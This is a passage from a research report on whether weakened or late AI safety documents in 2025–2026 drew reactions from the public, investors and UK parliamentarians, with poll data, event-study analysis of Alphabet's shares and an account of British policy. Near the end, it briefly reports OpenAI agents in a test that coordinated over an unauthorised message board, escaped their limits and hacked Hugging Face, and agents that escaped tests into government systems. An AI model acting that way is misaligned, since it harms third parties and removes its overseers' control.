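People who sincerely tell a pollster that companies should publish their tests may still not react when a company fails to do so. Answering the poll takes a few seconds, but to react, a person has to hear of the breach, know what the company promised, decide that it matters and find something to do about it.

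The evidence best fits the explanation that the public reacted little to weakened or late safety documents because most people hadn't heard about them. Press coverage was thin, and most people knew little about a bigger story in 2026. But this is an inference from other subjects, and no pollster has separately questioned the minority who did hear, so their reaction is unknown. Lack of awareness would be the full explanation only if that minority reacted strongly.

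It is harder to judge whether the public treats AI safety as a low priority. Americans favour safety over speed by wide margins when pollsters ask them to choose between the two. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), published by Fox News, reported that in December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach to AI over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. But few people face that trade-off in their own lives. Polls that rank AI safety against issues such as the cost of living or health care would be a better guide, but the search did not cover polls of that kind.

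Chatbot use is an indirect clue to how people would react to a missing safety document. According to Pew, the share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though the question changed slightly. In the same survey, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Many people are evidently uneasy about AI and use it anyway, so news of one missing document would have to worry them more than their general unease does before they stopped using it.

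Some people had no way to act as customers. Half of American adults used no chatbot in early 2026 and only 8% used Grok, so almost everyone who might have objected to xAI's missing report had no account to cancel. That doesn't explain inaction among ChatGPT's users, who were 44% of adults and could easily switch to a rival. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Claude overtook ChatGPT in American phone downloads for the first time during the Pentagon dispute, so some consumers do choose a chatbot by its maker's conduct when the story is prominent enough.

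People had weaker options as citizens. In the 2024 British survey, 50% said decisions about AI did not reflect their views and values, and 27% said they did. Two thirds of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively. People who want a rule but doubt anyone will enforce it have little reason to write to a politician when a company breaks a voluntary version of it.

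The polls also suggest another explanation, that a broken promise surprised nobody. Most Americans lacked confidence in AI companies before the 2025 lapses. When Verasight asked about regulations that the industry had proposed for itself, 43% of respondents thought the rules mainly served the companies and 9% thought they mainly protected the public. People who expect so little may feel they learn nothing from news of a missing report, and in a poll they would look the same as people who do not care.

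### How an experiment could separate the explanations

Existing polls indicate that the public probably did not know about the weakened or late safety documents, and they weaken the claim that chatbot users could not leave. They do not show whether people were indifferent or resigned, but an experiment could. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups. The first would read a neutral description of an AI company, the second would also learn that the company had promised to publish safety reports, and the third would also learn that it had broken that promise. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the promise, and comparing the second and third would show the damage from breaking it.

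If the third group trusted the company less and said they would leave it, ignorance would explain much of the public's silence. If they trusted it less but did not want to leave, the researchers could offer a rival chatbot from a company that had kept its promise. Anyone who then switched had lacked an alternative, while anyone who stayed cared more about something else. Varying the prices of the two products would show how much people would pay for the safer company's chatbot. If trust did not fall at all, asking participants what they had expected beforehand could show whether they were resigned or indifferent.

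Researchers may already have run such an experiment, but the search covered only polls, so there are no effect sizes to report here. Their absence is not evidence that promises don't matter. AI SHARE, a hub for surveys of attitudes to AI, is one place to look; several of the researchers behind Dreksler, Law and colleagues' *What Does the Public Think About AI?* helped to build it. Even a well-run experiment would probably overstate the reaction, because every participant would read the news and because saying you would change chatbots is easier than doing it.

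## Whether users, customers or investors reacted

Criticism of a company's safety documents costs it money only if people act on it. Users can switch to another chatbot, business customers can buy from a rival, and investors can sell their shares. Investors' reactions are the easiest to study because stock exchanges publish prices every day, while AI companies choose which usage figures to release and keep most of their contracts private.

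The search for evidence covered share prices and research on how markets respond to failures. It did not cover usage counts for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, surveys of why businesses change suppliers, funding rounds or shareholder resolutions. The omitted sources may all contain relevant evidence, so it is less clear whether users and customers reacted than whether investors did.

### Users and business customers

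The growth in chatbot use that Pew recorded does not show that each company kept its users after a lapse. A survey of all chatbot use cannot detect people who switch companies, and a company can lose some customers over a lapse while gaining many more for other reasons.

Many developers who pay for AI models could have switched providers easily. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, analysed records from OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to more than 400 models from competing companies. The average account used more than five models, and 70% of users bought from at least two providers. These customers could have dropped Gemini over a missing report by choosing another model from a list. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of AI use worldwide, and its customers are probably more technical than most, though that also makes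 them more likely to know what a model card is.

A researcher could use the same records to check whether customers left Gemini 2.5 Pro after the first articles about its missing report. The records contain each anonymous customer's daily use of each model, so use before and after the articles could be compared, with rival models as a control. Borri and colleagues used the data to study share prices instead. Detecting lost customers would be difficult because Gemini 2.5 Pro was new, and if its use was climbing quickly in those weeks, the growth could hide the loss of a few customers.

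Customers react to some corporate failures. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, which found that banks lost deposits after data breaches and that other breached companies' sales fell sharply. But customers of a breached bank have a personal reason to leave, since their own details may have leaked, and a missing safety report gives customers no such reason.

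Contracts won soon after a lapse are weak evidence of whether customers cared about it. xAI won a contract from the US Department of Defense in July 2025, the same month it released Grok 4 without a safety report and an earlier Grok praised Hitler on X. At most, this shows that neither event prevented the deal. Officials may have settled the terms before the release, and a government can ask a supplier for test results that the public never sees. A tender in which the buyer scored bidders on their safety documents would be better evidence, as would a customer who left and cited a lapse.

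### How an event study works

Economists use a method called an event study to test whether a piece of news changed a company's value. It has four steps:

1. Choose the day on which investors could first have learned the news.
2. Estimate the share's expected return, the price change that the wider market would lead us to expect that day. The simplest formula is α + β × the market's return. β is the share's usual move when the market moves by 1%, and α is its average daily drift, which is small enough to ignore for a single day. Researchers estimate both from a long run of other days.
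3. Subtract the expected return from the actual one. The difference is the abnormal return. Researchers who expect the news to spread slowly add up the abnormal returns of several days.
4. Compare the result with the share's ordinary fluctuations. If it is more than about twice the standard deviation of abnormal returns on normal days (1.96 times, to be exact), chance alone would produce a move that large less than one day in 20. By convention, researchers call such a result statistically significant.

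The last step determines how large a reaction must be to be detectable. If the daily abnormal return of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a standard deviation of 1.5%, its shares would have to fall about 3% more than expected to stand out. Alphabet was worth $1.80 trillion on 4 April 2025 (StockCharts, *Alphabet Inc*) and about $2.42 trillion on 21 August (Stocknear, *Alphabet Inc. (GOOG)*). A 3% fall would have cost shareholders about $54 billion in April and $73 billion in August.

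The 1.5% figure is an assumption, but the share's total volatility gives a rough check on it. The company-specific part must be smaller than the total, which includes movements of the whole market. Total volatility in August 2025 was 21% a year, or about 1.3% a day, according to Options Analysis Suite's *GOOG Options History* (2025), so a fall of 2.6% would certainly have stood out. AlphaQuery's *Alphabet Inc. (GOOG)* gives a much higher 30-day volatility on 11 April, 50% a year or about 3.2% a day. Much of this came from the market, but in the worst case only a fall of more than 6%, or roughly $110 billion, would have stood out.

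Adding up share-price returns over several days captures the reactions of investors who read the news late, but it also adds unrelated fluctuation. Over three days, a daily standard deviation of 1.5% becomes 2.6%, and the fall needed to distinguish a reaction from ordinary price movement rises to about 5%.

### Alphabet's shares on three days in 2025

Alphabet is the best case for the method because its shares trade publicly and its lapse drew more press coverage than most. Three natural dates to use are 9 April, when Fortune reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no safety report; 16 April, when Google published the thin model card; and 29 August, when TIME and Fortune covered the UK parliamentarians' letter.

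| Date | Alphabet | S&P 500 index | Abnormal return | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April | +9.7% | +9.5% | +0.1% | Trump paused most of his tariffs |
| 16 April | −2.4% over three trading days | −2.2% on the last of them | Probably small | Limits on chip exports, a warning from the Federal Reserve |
| 29 August | +0.6% | – | +0.6%, ignoring the market | A search antitrust ruling the following week |

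On 8 April Alphabet's class A shares closed at $144.70, their lowest close of 2025, according to Convex Trade's *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2025*. The next day they rose 9.7% because President Trump had paused his tariffs for 90 days, BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported. The S&P 500 rose 9.5%, according to IG (2025). Stocknear put Alphabet's β at 1.01 that August. At that β, its expected return on 9 April was 9.6%, so its abnormal return was +0.1%, effectively zero.

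The Nasdaq 100, which holds more technology companies, rose 12.2% that day. If we use that index instead and assume that Alphabet normally moves one for one with it, Alphabet's abnormal return was −2.5%. Alphabet also had the smallest gain among the seven largest technology companies, whose rises ranged from 9.68% to 22.69%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Magnificent Seven rides again as Trump pauses tariffs, adds US$1.5tril in value* (2025). These figures are weak evidence that the Fortune article affected the share price, because a 2.5% shortfall is smaller than even the 3% threshold, and a company that tariffs had hurt less would also gain less from their suspension.

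The data for 16 April are less complete, but a large reaction looks unlikely. Alphabet's class C shares, which trade at almost the same price as class A, closed at $159.40 on Friday 11 April and $155.50 the following Wednesday, according to MarketMinute's *Google Stock Dips Amid Antitrust Ruling and Market Volatility* (2025). That is a fall of 2.4% over three trading days. The S&P 500 fell 2.2% on the Wednesday alone, according to WNYT's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 4/16/2025* (2025). For Alphabet to have had an abnormal return of −3% that day, its shares would have had to rise about 3% over the Monday and Tuesday.

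Investors had more important news than a model card to consider on 16 April. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said new export restrictions would cost it $5.5 billion, and its shares fell 7%, according to Fortune (2025). The head of the Federal Reserve also warned that tariffs could slow growth and raise prices.

The effect of Google's safety report is even harder to isolate the next day, 17 April, because Fortune published its article on the six-page card the same day a US court ruled that Google held unlawful monopolies in online advertising technology. Alphabet fell 1.4% while the S&P 500 rose 0.1% (Noonan, 2025, *Why Alphabet Stock Fell Today*), an abnormal return of about −1.5%. The ruling probably caused most of that fall. Even so, the fall was only half of what would count as significant, so an adverse ruling on a core Google business did not clearly stand out from ordinary fluctuations.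 A safety report would have had to upset investors more than the ruling did to have a visible effect on the price.

Alphabet's class A shares rose 0.6% on 29 August, the day of the letter, from $211.64 to $212.91, according to TipRanks' *Alphabet Class A (GOOGL) Historical Prices*. This figure is not adjusted for the market's return, but for the letter to have caused a significant fall, the market would have had to rise by about 3.6% that day, and it did not come close to that. US exchanges then closed for a long weekend, and the shares lost 0.7% on 2 September, the next trading day.

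Alphabet's shares jumped 9.1% on 3 September, adding more than $200 billion to the company's value, because an antitrust ruling on Google's search business avoided the harshest penalties the government had sought. A researcher who measured the reaction to the parliamentarians' letter accusing the company of breaking its promises over three trading days would therefore have found a 9% rise caused by the ruling. This is why event studies use short windows and researchers have to check them for other news.

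In April investors had other reasons to like a fast release. BNN Bloomberg reported that they feared AI would draw users away from Google's search engine, and that some saw this as a threat to the company's existence. On 24 April Alphabet published strong quarterly results, and its shares rose as much as 5% in after-hours trading (Oreskovic, 2025, *Google wows Wall Street with strong Q1*). In his statement on the quarter, chief executive Sundar Pichai called Gemini 2.5 "our most intelligent AI model" (Bowman, 2025, *ii view*). Google did not publish the model's results on dangerous capabilities until 28 April.

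Alphabet's shares ended 2025 up 65%. They gained 38% in the third quarter, their best quarter since 2005, which Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s AI Strength Fuels Biggest Quarterly Jump Since 2005* (2025) linked to investors' growing confidence in the company's AI. By April 2026 its market value had doubled in a year to $4.4 trillion, according to Liedtke (2026), in *Google shares hit all-time high on blowout earnings*. These gains rule out a lasting collapse in confidence, but nobody knows whether the shares would have risen further if Google had published its report on time.

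### How shares respond to visible failures

Studies that average many events can detect smaller effects than studies of a single event, because unrelated fluctuations partly cancel out. The search found no studies of missing safety reports, but researchers have studied more visible failures.

The largest reported loss comes from *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024), which found an average short-term abnormal loss of 21% at five American banks and financial companies that had AI incidents. The rest of the industry lost 0.13% over three days. With only five companies, one collapse can determine the average, so the 21% is weak evidence of what a typical incident costs. The companies with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than others. Their AI failures may have caused these problems,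 but investors may equally have been selling shares in companies already in trouble.

Celeny and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 167 cyber incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. They found these by filtering 106,248 news headlines with keywords and a language model, then checking the last few hundred by hand. From the day before each incident to the day after, the average abnormal return was a loss of 0.74% to 0.89%, depending on how they calculated the expected return. Earlier researchers had found similar losses.

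Earlier studies had usually found a loss of this size statistically significant. Celeny and colleagues did too with the usual calculation, at least by a lenient standard, but not after two corrections. The first accounts for share prices often becoming more volatile around an incident, which means a company's calm days understate how much its price can move by chance. The second accounts for companies whose shares move together, because 73 such companies provide less information than 73 independent ones.

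The second correction divides the t-statistic (the average loss relative to its margin of error) by √(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of companies and r is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. Celeny and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.012, but with 73 companies this is enough to divide the t-statistic by 1.37. In the main version of the test, the two corrections together reduced the t-statistic from −1.86 to −0.70, well short of the −1.96 needed for statistical significance.

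The companies may still have lost money. The corrections did not change the estimated average loss, but they reduced the researchers' confidence that it was not due to chance. Data breaches were the only type of incident with a significant loss, averaging about 1.3%, or $1.9 billion. Since the team tested ten types, one could easily have appeared significant by chance, but the finding fits the idea that investors react more when a failure has identifiable victims who may sue or leave.

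These results suggest that the effect of a late safety report on a company's share price would be hard to measure. Cyber incidents, which stop work or expose customers' data, lowered share prices by about 0.8% on average. If abnormal returns over three days have a standard deviation of 2.6%, it would take about 40 independent lapses to distinguish an average fall of that size from chance. Only two of the six disputed releases of 2024 and 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4, came from publicly traded companies.

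### Whether investors price AI risk

Investors might respond to AI risk gradually, by demanding a higher return from companies more exposed to it, which economists call "pricing" the risk. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested this with 7,787 articles about AI risk that The Wall Street Journal published between 2016 and 2025. She sorted their topics into the seven kinds of risk in a catalogue maintained at MIT, measured how each company's shares moved with unexpected news about each kind, and checked whether the more sensitive shares earned higher returns.

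Only the factor labelled misinformation was reliably priced. The shares most sensitive to it earned about half a percentage point a month more than the least sensitive, after adjusting for other known causes of high returns. The label is misleading, because the factor's peaks came mainly from news about AI policy, including the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and voluntary safety commitments by technology companies. Shen interprets this to mean that such news makes future rules clearer, and that investors want compensation for holding shares that do badly when the rules are uncertain.

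The category closest to safety reports, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", did not yield a usable factor, so she could not test it. Her method would also miss most lapses, such as a late report on Gemini, because each is trouble at a single company. Investors can protect themselves against such trouble by holding shares in many companies, so they have no reason to demand extra return for it.

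New models, by contrast, move share prices quickly. Borri and colleagues identified the companies whose shares usually rise when AI use grows. Over the five days around the release of a frontier model, these companies outperformed those least tied to AI by 1.7%. After adjustment for other influences, the gap fell to 0.9% and was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The figure covers many companies that use or supply AI, not just the developer, so it does not measure what the developer earns by releasing early. It does suggest that investors watch release dates and would notice if a safety report delayed a release.

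Investors may also have had little information about AI failures. American law requires publicly traded companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm with the official filings of the companies involved. For half of the incidents, the company disclosed that type of risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

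Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or to the supply of reliable information. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that companies disclose the risks that could cost them money, and that harms to society rarely cost them money because no single victim can hold the company to account. They used language models to classify incidents and filings, though a human who checked a sample mostly agreed with the results.

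Allmendinger and colleagues also cite Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. Similarly, if investors already assumed that AI companies would treat voluntary promises loosely, a late report gave them no new information and so no reason to buy or sell. But a flat share price could also mean that investors did not know about the late report or did not care.

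Mandatory disclosure can improve safety. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, according to research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite. The operators had to report specific numbers that investors could compare, and they were legally liable for misleading statements. The White House and Seoul commitments gave investors neither comparable numbers nor that legal protection.

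### What "no commercial effect found" means

Investors did not take tens of billions of dollars off Alphabet's value on any of the three days because of its safety documents, unless other news on the same day hid the loss. A smaller loss could easily have gone unnoticed. A fall of 0.1% in August 2025 would have been undetectable in the share price, yet it would have cost shareholders about $2.4 billion, far more than it costs to write a model card. We therefore cannot conclude from the lack of a visible fall that publishing on time would have been a bad investment. But managers had no visible market reason to publish, and a loss they cannot see is unlikely to change what they do. Fines under the newer laws would be easier to see.

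The finding hardly applies to OpenAI and xAI, which released four of the six disputed models. Neither had publicly traded shares in 2025, so there is no daily price for an event study to measure. Neither was required to file the annual reports that Allmendinger and colleagues used. Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, but its share price reflects so many other businesses that a reaction to OpenAI's system cards would not be visible in it.

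A private company has no public share price, so the closest equivalent is the valuation it agrees with investors when it raises money. Only a few large investors take part in each round, rounds can be many months apart, and the company may show participants test results that it has not published. Revenue, new models and the mood of the industry can all change between rounds. If OpenAI's valuation rose after it loosened its framework, investors might have ignored the change, approved of it, or valued the company slightly less because of it while raising the valuation for other reasons. The terms of a deal would be more informative than the price, for instance if an investor had made its funding conditional on timely safety reports, but companies rarely publish those terms.

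## How UK parliamentarians and ministers responded

Investors gave Google no visible reason to publish its safety results sooner, but politicians could still press it to do so. Political pressure was likely in the UK, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit and is home to both UK AISI and Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. No British law required a safety report, so parliamentarians could only question ministers, write to the company and hold inquiries. They had already tried this in 2024, in a dispute over access to unreleased models.

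### The 2024 dispute over unreleased models

Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed to give UK AISI their latest models ahead of release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had still not given access when Politico reported on the subject in April 2024, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI a model before release. Anthropic had launched Claude 3 without leaving UK AISI any time to test it, and its co-founder Jack Clark called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

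The two lists differ because the Ada Lovelace Institute does not count Meta among the companies that made the commitment. If its list is right, Meta broke no promise by withholding its models, and the accusation is strongest against OpenAI and Anthropic. UK AISI's publications are consistent with Politico's account. The first results it announced, in its *Fourth progress report* of May 2024, came from tests on models that the public could already use. This is weak evidence, since the institute could have tested unreleased models without publishing the results.

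The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the dispute that month. It wrote that the report, if true, "would undermine the delivery of the institute's mission". According to Computer Weekly, the committee asked the government which models UK AISI had tested before release, what it had found, and whether any developer had refused to make changes that the institute asked for. It also requested a list of the models the institute had failed to obtain. With an election approaching, the committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and report the developer's justification.

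The technology department responded to doubts about voluntary promises by saying that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". This did not address the complaint, which was about the companies' promise at Bletchley to hand over models before release. In Seoul, they made a looser promise to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

During the campaign for the July 2024 election, which Labour won, Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, TIME reported. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, so as to stay closer to the Trump administration's hands-off approach. The requirement was still not in place when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro the following month.

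### Three written questions and a protest

Google had been the exception in 2024 and had given UK AISI several earlier generations of Gemini. In April 2025 it would not tell Fortune whether the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The government could also have answered, because UK AISI was part of the technology department. That summer, ministers received three written questions about the Seoul commitments.

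| Asked | Answered | What the technology secretary had to answer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | 2 July | Whether he would hold discussions with Google on its compliance |
| 2 July | 7 July | What assessment he had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 2 July | 7 July | What steps he was taking to help ensure that all signatories honoured their commitments |

Feryal Clark, a junior minister in the department, answered all three. In her answer on discussions with Google, she wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" (Clark, 2025, *Google*). She said UK AISI was in discussions with every major developer, including Google DeepMind, about putting their safety frameworks into practice. She also welcomed Google's "recently published framework", which she said prioritised the risk of deception by AI models, and its plans to publish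 safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Clark gave the same answer about Gemini 2.5 Pro word for word, including a typing error ("discussions will all major developers"). In her reply about the other signatories (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*), she removed the references to Google but kept the error.

Clark did not say whether Google had complied. Her expectation that companies would keep their promises did not show whether she thought they had, and her praise for Google's framework, which sets out general policy, did not answer a question about one model. She could have said whether and when UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro without judging Google. Google disclosed this itself eight weeks later, so it is hard to see what harm an earlier answer would have done. She was most likely cautious because UK AISI depended on the companies' goodwill, and accusing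 one of them of breaking its word might have led it to withhold its next model.

On 30 June, PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet outside Google DeepMind's office. The event page lists 129 people as having gone, though that figure probably counts online registrations. The first question, about discussions with Google, came six days before the protest, so the protest did not prompt it, although the campaign leading up to it may have. The other two questions came two days after the protest, and one of them named the model the protesters were complaining about. The protest may have prompted these two questions, but so may Clark's unhelpful answer to the first, which appeared on the same day as they did.

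### The open letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI UK published its open letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, on 29 August. The signatories called the way Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They rejected the "experimental" label as an excuse, on the grounds that a company has deployed a model once anyone on the internet can use it. They asked Google to:

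1. define "deployment" so that it covers any publicly accessible model;
2. publish a specific timeline for the safety reports on all its future models;
3. state, for each release, which government agencies and other outsiders are testing the model, and exactly when.

These requests are modest for a movement that wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI. The signatories did not ask Google to withdraw the model or accept regulation, which probably made it easier for PauseAI UK to recruit politicians from more than ten parties. The Seoul text is vague on all three points, so the requests went beyond what Google had clearly promised. The signatories wanted Google to keep its existing commitments and to fill these gaps.

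Google did not publicly accept any of the three requests. A spokesperson told TIME that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments" and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI, with Gemini 2.5 "no exception". The company told Nolan that it stood by its testing and reporting processes.

Google partly met the third request for this one model by naming its outside testers to TIME, but it gave no dates for the tests. It also admitted that UK AISI had received the model only after release, which weakened its general defence because the signatories had quoted Google's promise to test "before deploying". PauseAI UK's page for the letter shows no reply from Hassabis. He may have answered privately, but the campaigners would have had good reason to publish an answer.

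### Who signed, and what the letter could compel

The 63 signatories were a small minority in every legislature they came from.

| Legislature | Signatories | Seats in August 2025 | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 | 650 | 2% |
| House of Lords, peers | 20 | No fixed number | – |
| House of Lords, bishops | 2 | 26 | 8% |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 | 129 | 8% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 | 90 | 11% |
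| Welsh Parliament | 7 | 60 | 12% |

TIME and Fortune both gave the number of signatories as 60. PauseAI UK had shown TIME the letter before publishing it, so 60 may have been the count before three more people signed, or it may be a round number. Both outlets correctly wrote of "parliamentarians" or "lawmakers", but neither broke the total down by House, and a reader could easily have assumed that all 60 were members of the Commons.

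The 14 MPs who signed were unrepresentative of the Commons. They included all four Green MPs and all four from Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, but only three from Labour, which was in government and could have changed the law. The other three were two Conservatives and an independent. The signatories' experience carries more weight than their number, since they include Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, and George Freeman, a former science minister.

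PauseAI's volunteers gathered signatures by emailing their own MPs, so they found only sympathetic MPs who had a volunteer in their constituency. The number of signatures is therefore only a rough guide to opinion in Parliament. Peers have no constituents, so the campaigners must have reached them in some other way.

The letter could embarrass Google but could not compel it to act. The signatories wrote as individuals, and Google had no duty to reply. Parliament has stronger tools. Ministers are expected to answer written questions, though they can do so without giving information, and select committees can call witnesses and demand documents.

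### What ministers told Parliament in 2026

Kanishka Narayan joined the technology department on 7 September 2025, nine days after the letter, and became its AI minister. In January 2026 he was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their newest models before release, as Google had with Gemini 3. In a reply titled *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), he said the government did not give "a running commentary" on which models it was testing or had access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities. He added that UK AISI aimed to publish results where it could.

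This was much the same list the science committee had asked for in May 2024. The question was about models already on sale, and secrecy is harder to defend for these than for models a company has not yet announced. An answer would have revealed only which companies had cooperated.

The next month two signatories of the letter, Baroness Chakrabarti and Sir Desmond Swayne, questioned Narayan in person. Both sit on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which was holding an inquiry into AI and had already heard from Google, Microsoft and Meta. According to the committee's transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Chakrabarti asked which regulators could stop the deployment of an AI system that posed serious risks. Narayan gave one example, the legal conditions on automated decision-making, and said that most regulators check compliance after release.

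Chakrabarti then suggested that the UK had no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines. Narayan did not dispute this. He thought AI was more like the internet than a medicine, and said that enforcement after release, together with UK AISI's work with developers before it, was "an appropriate starting position". Swayne asked why the UK had not ratified a Council of Europe treaty on AI that it had signed 18 months earlier. Neither questioner mentioned Google's promises, and the inquiry covered human rights in general. Still, Chakrabarti's questions exposed the problem behind the Gemini dispute more clearly than any of the written answers, because the minister could not name an authority with a general power to hold back a dangerous model.

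In May an MP asked Narayan whether relying on voluntary commitments was insufficient, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). Narayan pointed to the regulations that apply when people use AI, and to new powers to bring chatbots under rules on illegal content. Those powers concern what users see rather than the testing and publication covered by the commitments. In July he told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. He also said that UK AISI was receiving recent models before release, and named Google DeepMind as a supplier. He had refused to give this kind of commentary in January.

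The science committee returned to the subject after an incident that same month. During a test, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) communicated through an unauthorised message board, escaped their limits and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. On 4 September the committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked how confident the government was in developers' testing before release, what reporting rules covered such incidents, and whether voluntary commitments "remain sufficient in light of this incident". She asked for a reply by 18 September and intended to publish it, but a search found none.

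### British legislation by December 2026

At the start of December 2026 the UK still had no law on frontier AI. Narayan had come closest to promising one on 12 October, in a speech at Imperial College London. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, and he told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that the plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A few days before the speech, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the government as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

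On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the closest thing to a frontier AI bill. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators of essential services such as health and energy report serious attacks within 24 hours. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described the amendment as a power to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, but Smith's (2026) commentary, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

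If Smith is right, ministers would gain a legal way to access models that companies had declined to share. Neither account mentions a duty to publish safety reports. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, Lord Tarassenko proposed separate amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI and cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as "upcoming" on 1 December.

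In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published two weeks earlier, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the British framework. Five of them are in areas where companies had already made voluntary promises.

| Gap identified by the committee | Earlier voluntary promise |
|---|---|
| No statutory power to obtain models | Bletchley: let governments test models before release |
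| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Seoul: set thresholds for intolerable risk |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Seoul: consider outside evaluations, as appropriate |
| No safety evidence before release | Seoul: assess risks before deployment |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Seoul: do not deploy a model whose risks remain too high |

The committee praised UK AISI's work but noted that it is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to models before release. Foreign governments can also interrupt that cooperation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported in October that the Trump administration had temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using leading American models, and that UK AISI had only recently resumed its tests.

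Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, gave evidence to senior MPs on 30 November. He cited a letter in which UK AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He mainly proposed a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Developers would be open about what they know, and independent experts would check how they manage risks. For now, though, he was asking companies to be transparent and offering them UK AISI's help, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. This arrangement was voluntary, like the one made at Seoul two and a half years earlier.

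### How much the campaign achieved

The main evidence that the campaign had an effect is Google's answer to TIME about UK AISI. Google gave it to a reporter who was writing about the campaign's complaint, and no other explanation fits the timing as well. The effect was real but small, since Google disclosed the testers of only one model, five months after its release, and made no commitment about the next one.

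The case is weaker for ministers. Parliamentary questions did oblige them to reply, and in July they said on record that the government expected companies to keep their promises, but they did not say whether Google had kept its own. This also weakened the letter, because Google could claim to be keeping its promises without any risk that the government, as co-host of the summit, would contradict it.

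Security incidents explain the later movement towards legislation better than the letter does, and the politicians involved could make their case without a late model card. Onwurah asked her question about voluntary commitments because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The business committee blamed the loss of trust in AI on agents that had escaped from tests and entered government systems. Burnham spoke a few days after a cyberattack, apparently assisted by AI, forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline.

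The letter may still have influenced individuals. Chakrabarti's questions in February show that she cared about what happens before an AI system reaches the public, though she may have cared before she signed. Debates on the cyber bill are a better test of the letter's influence, because the 20 peers who signed can speak in them. If any of them cites Gemini 2.5 Pro to argue for a power to test models, that would be the first evidence linking the letter to British law.

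## Whether the lapses shaped laws in the United States and the European Union

By the end of 2026, California, New York and the European Union had each turned parts of the voluntary promises into legal duties, but the UK had not. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, SB 53, six months after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. But lawmakers explained the law by citing the promises and the growing dangers of the models, not the companies' failures to publish. US senators came closer to citing a lapse, but their letters led to no law.

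### The letters from Congress to OpenAI

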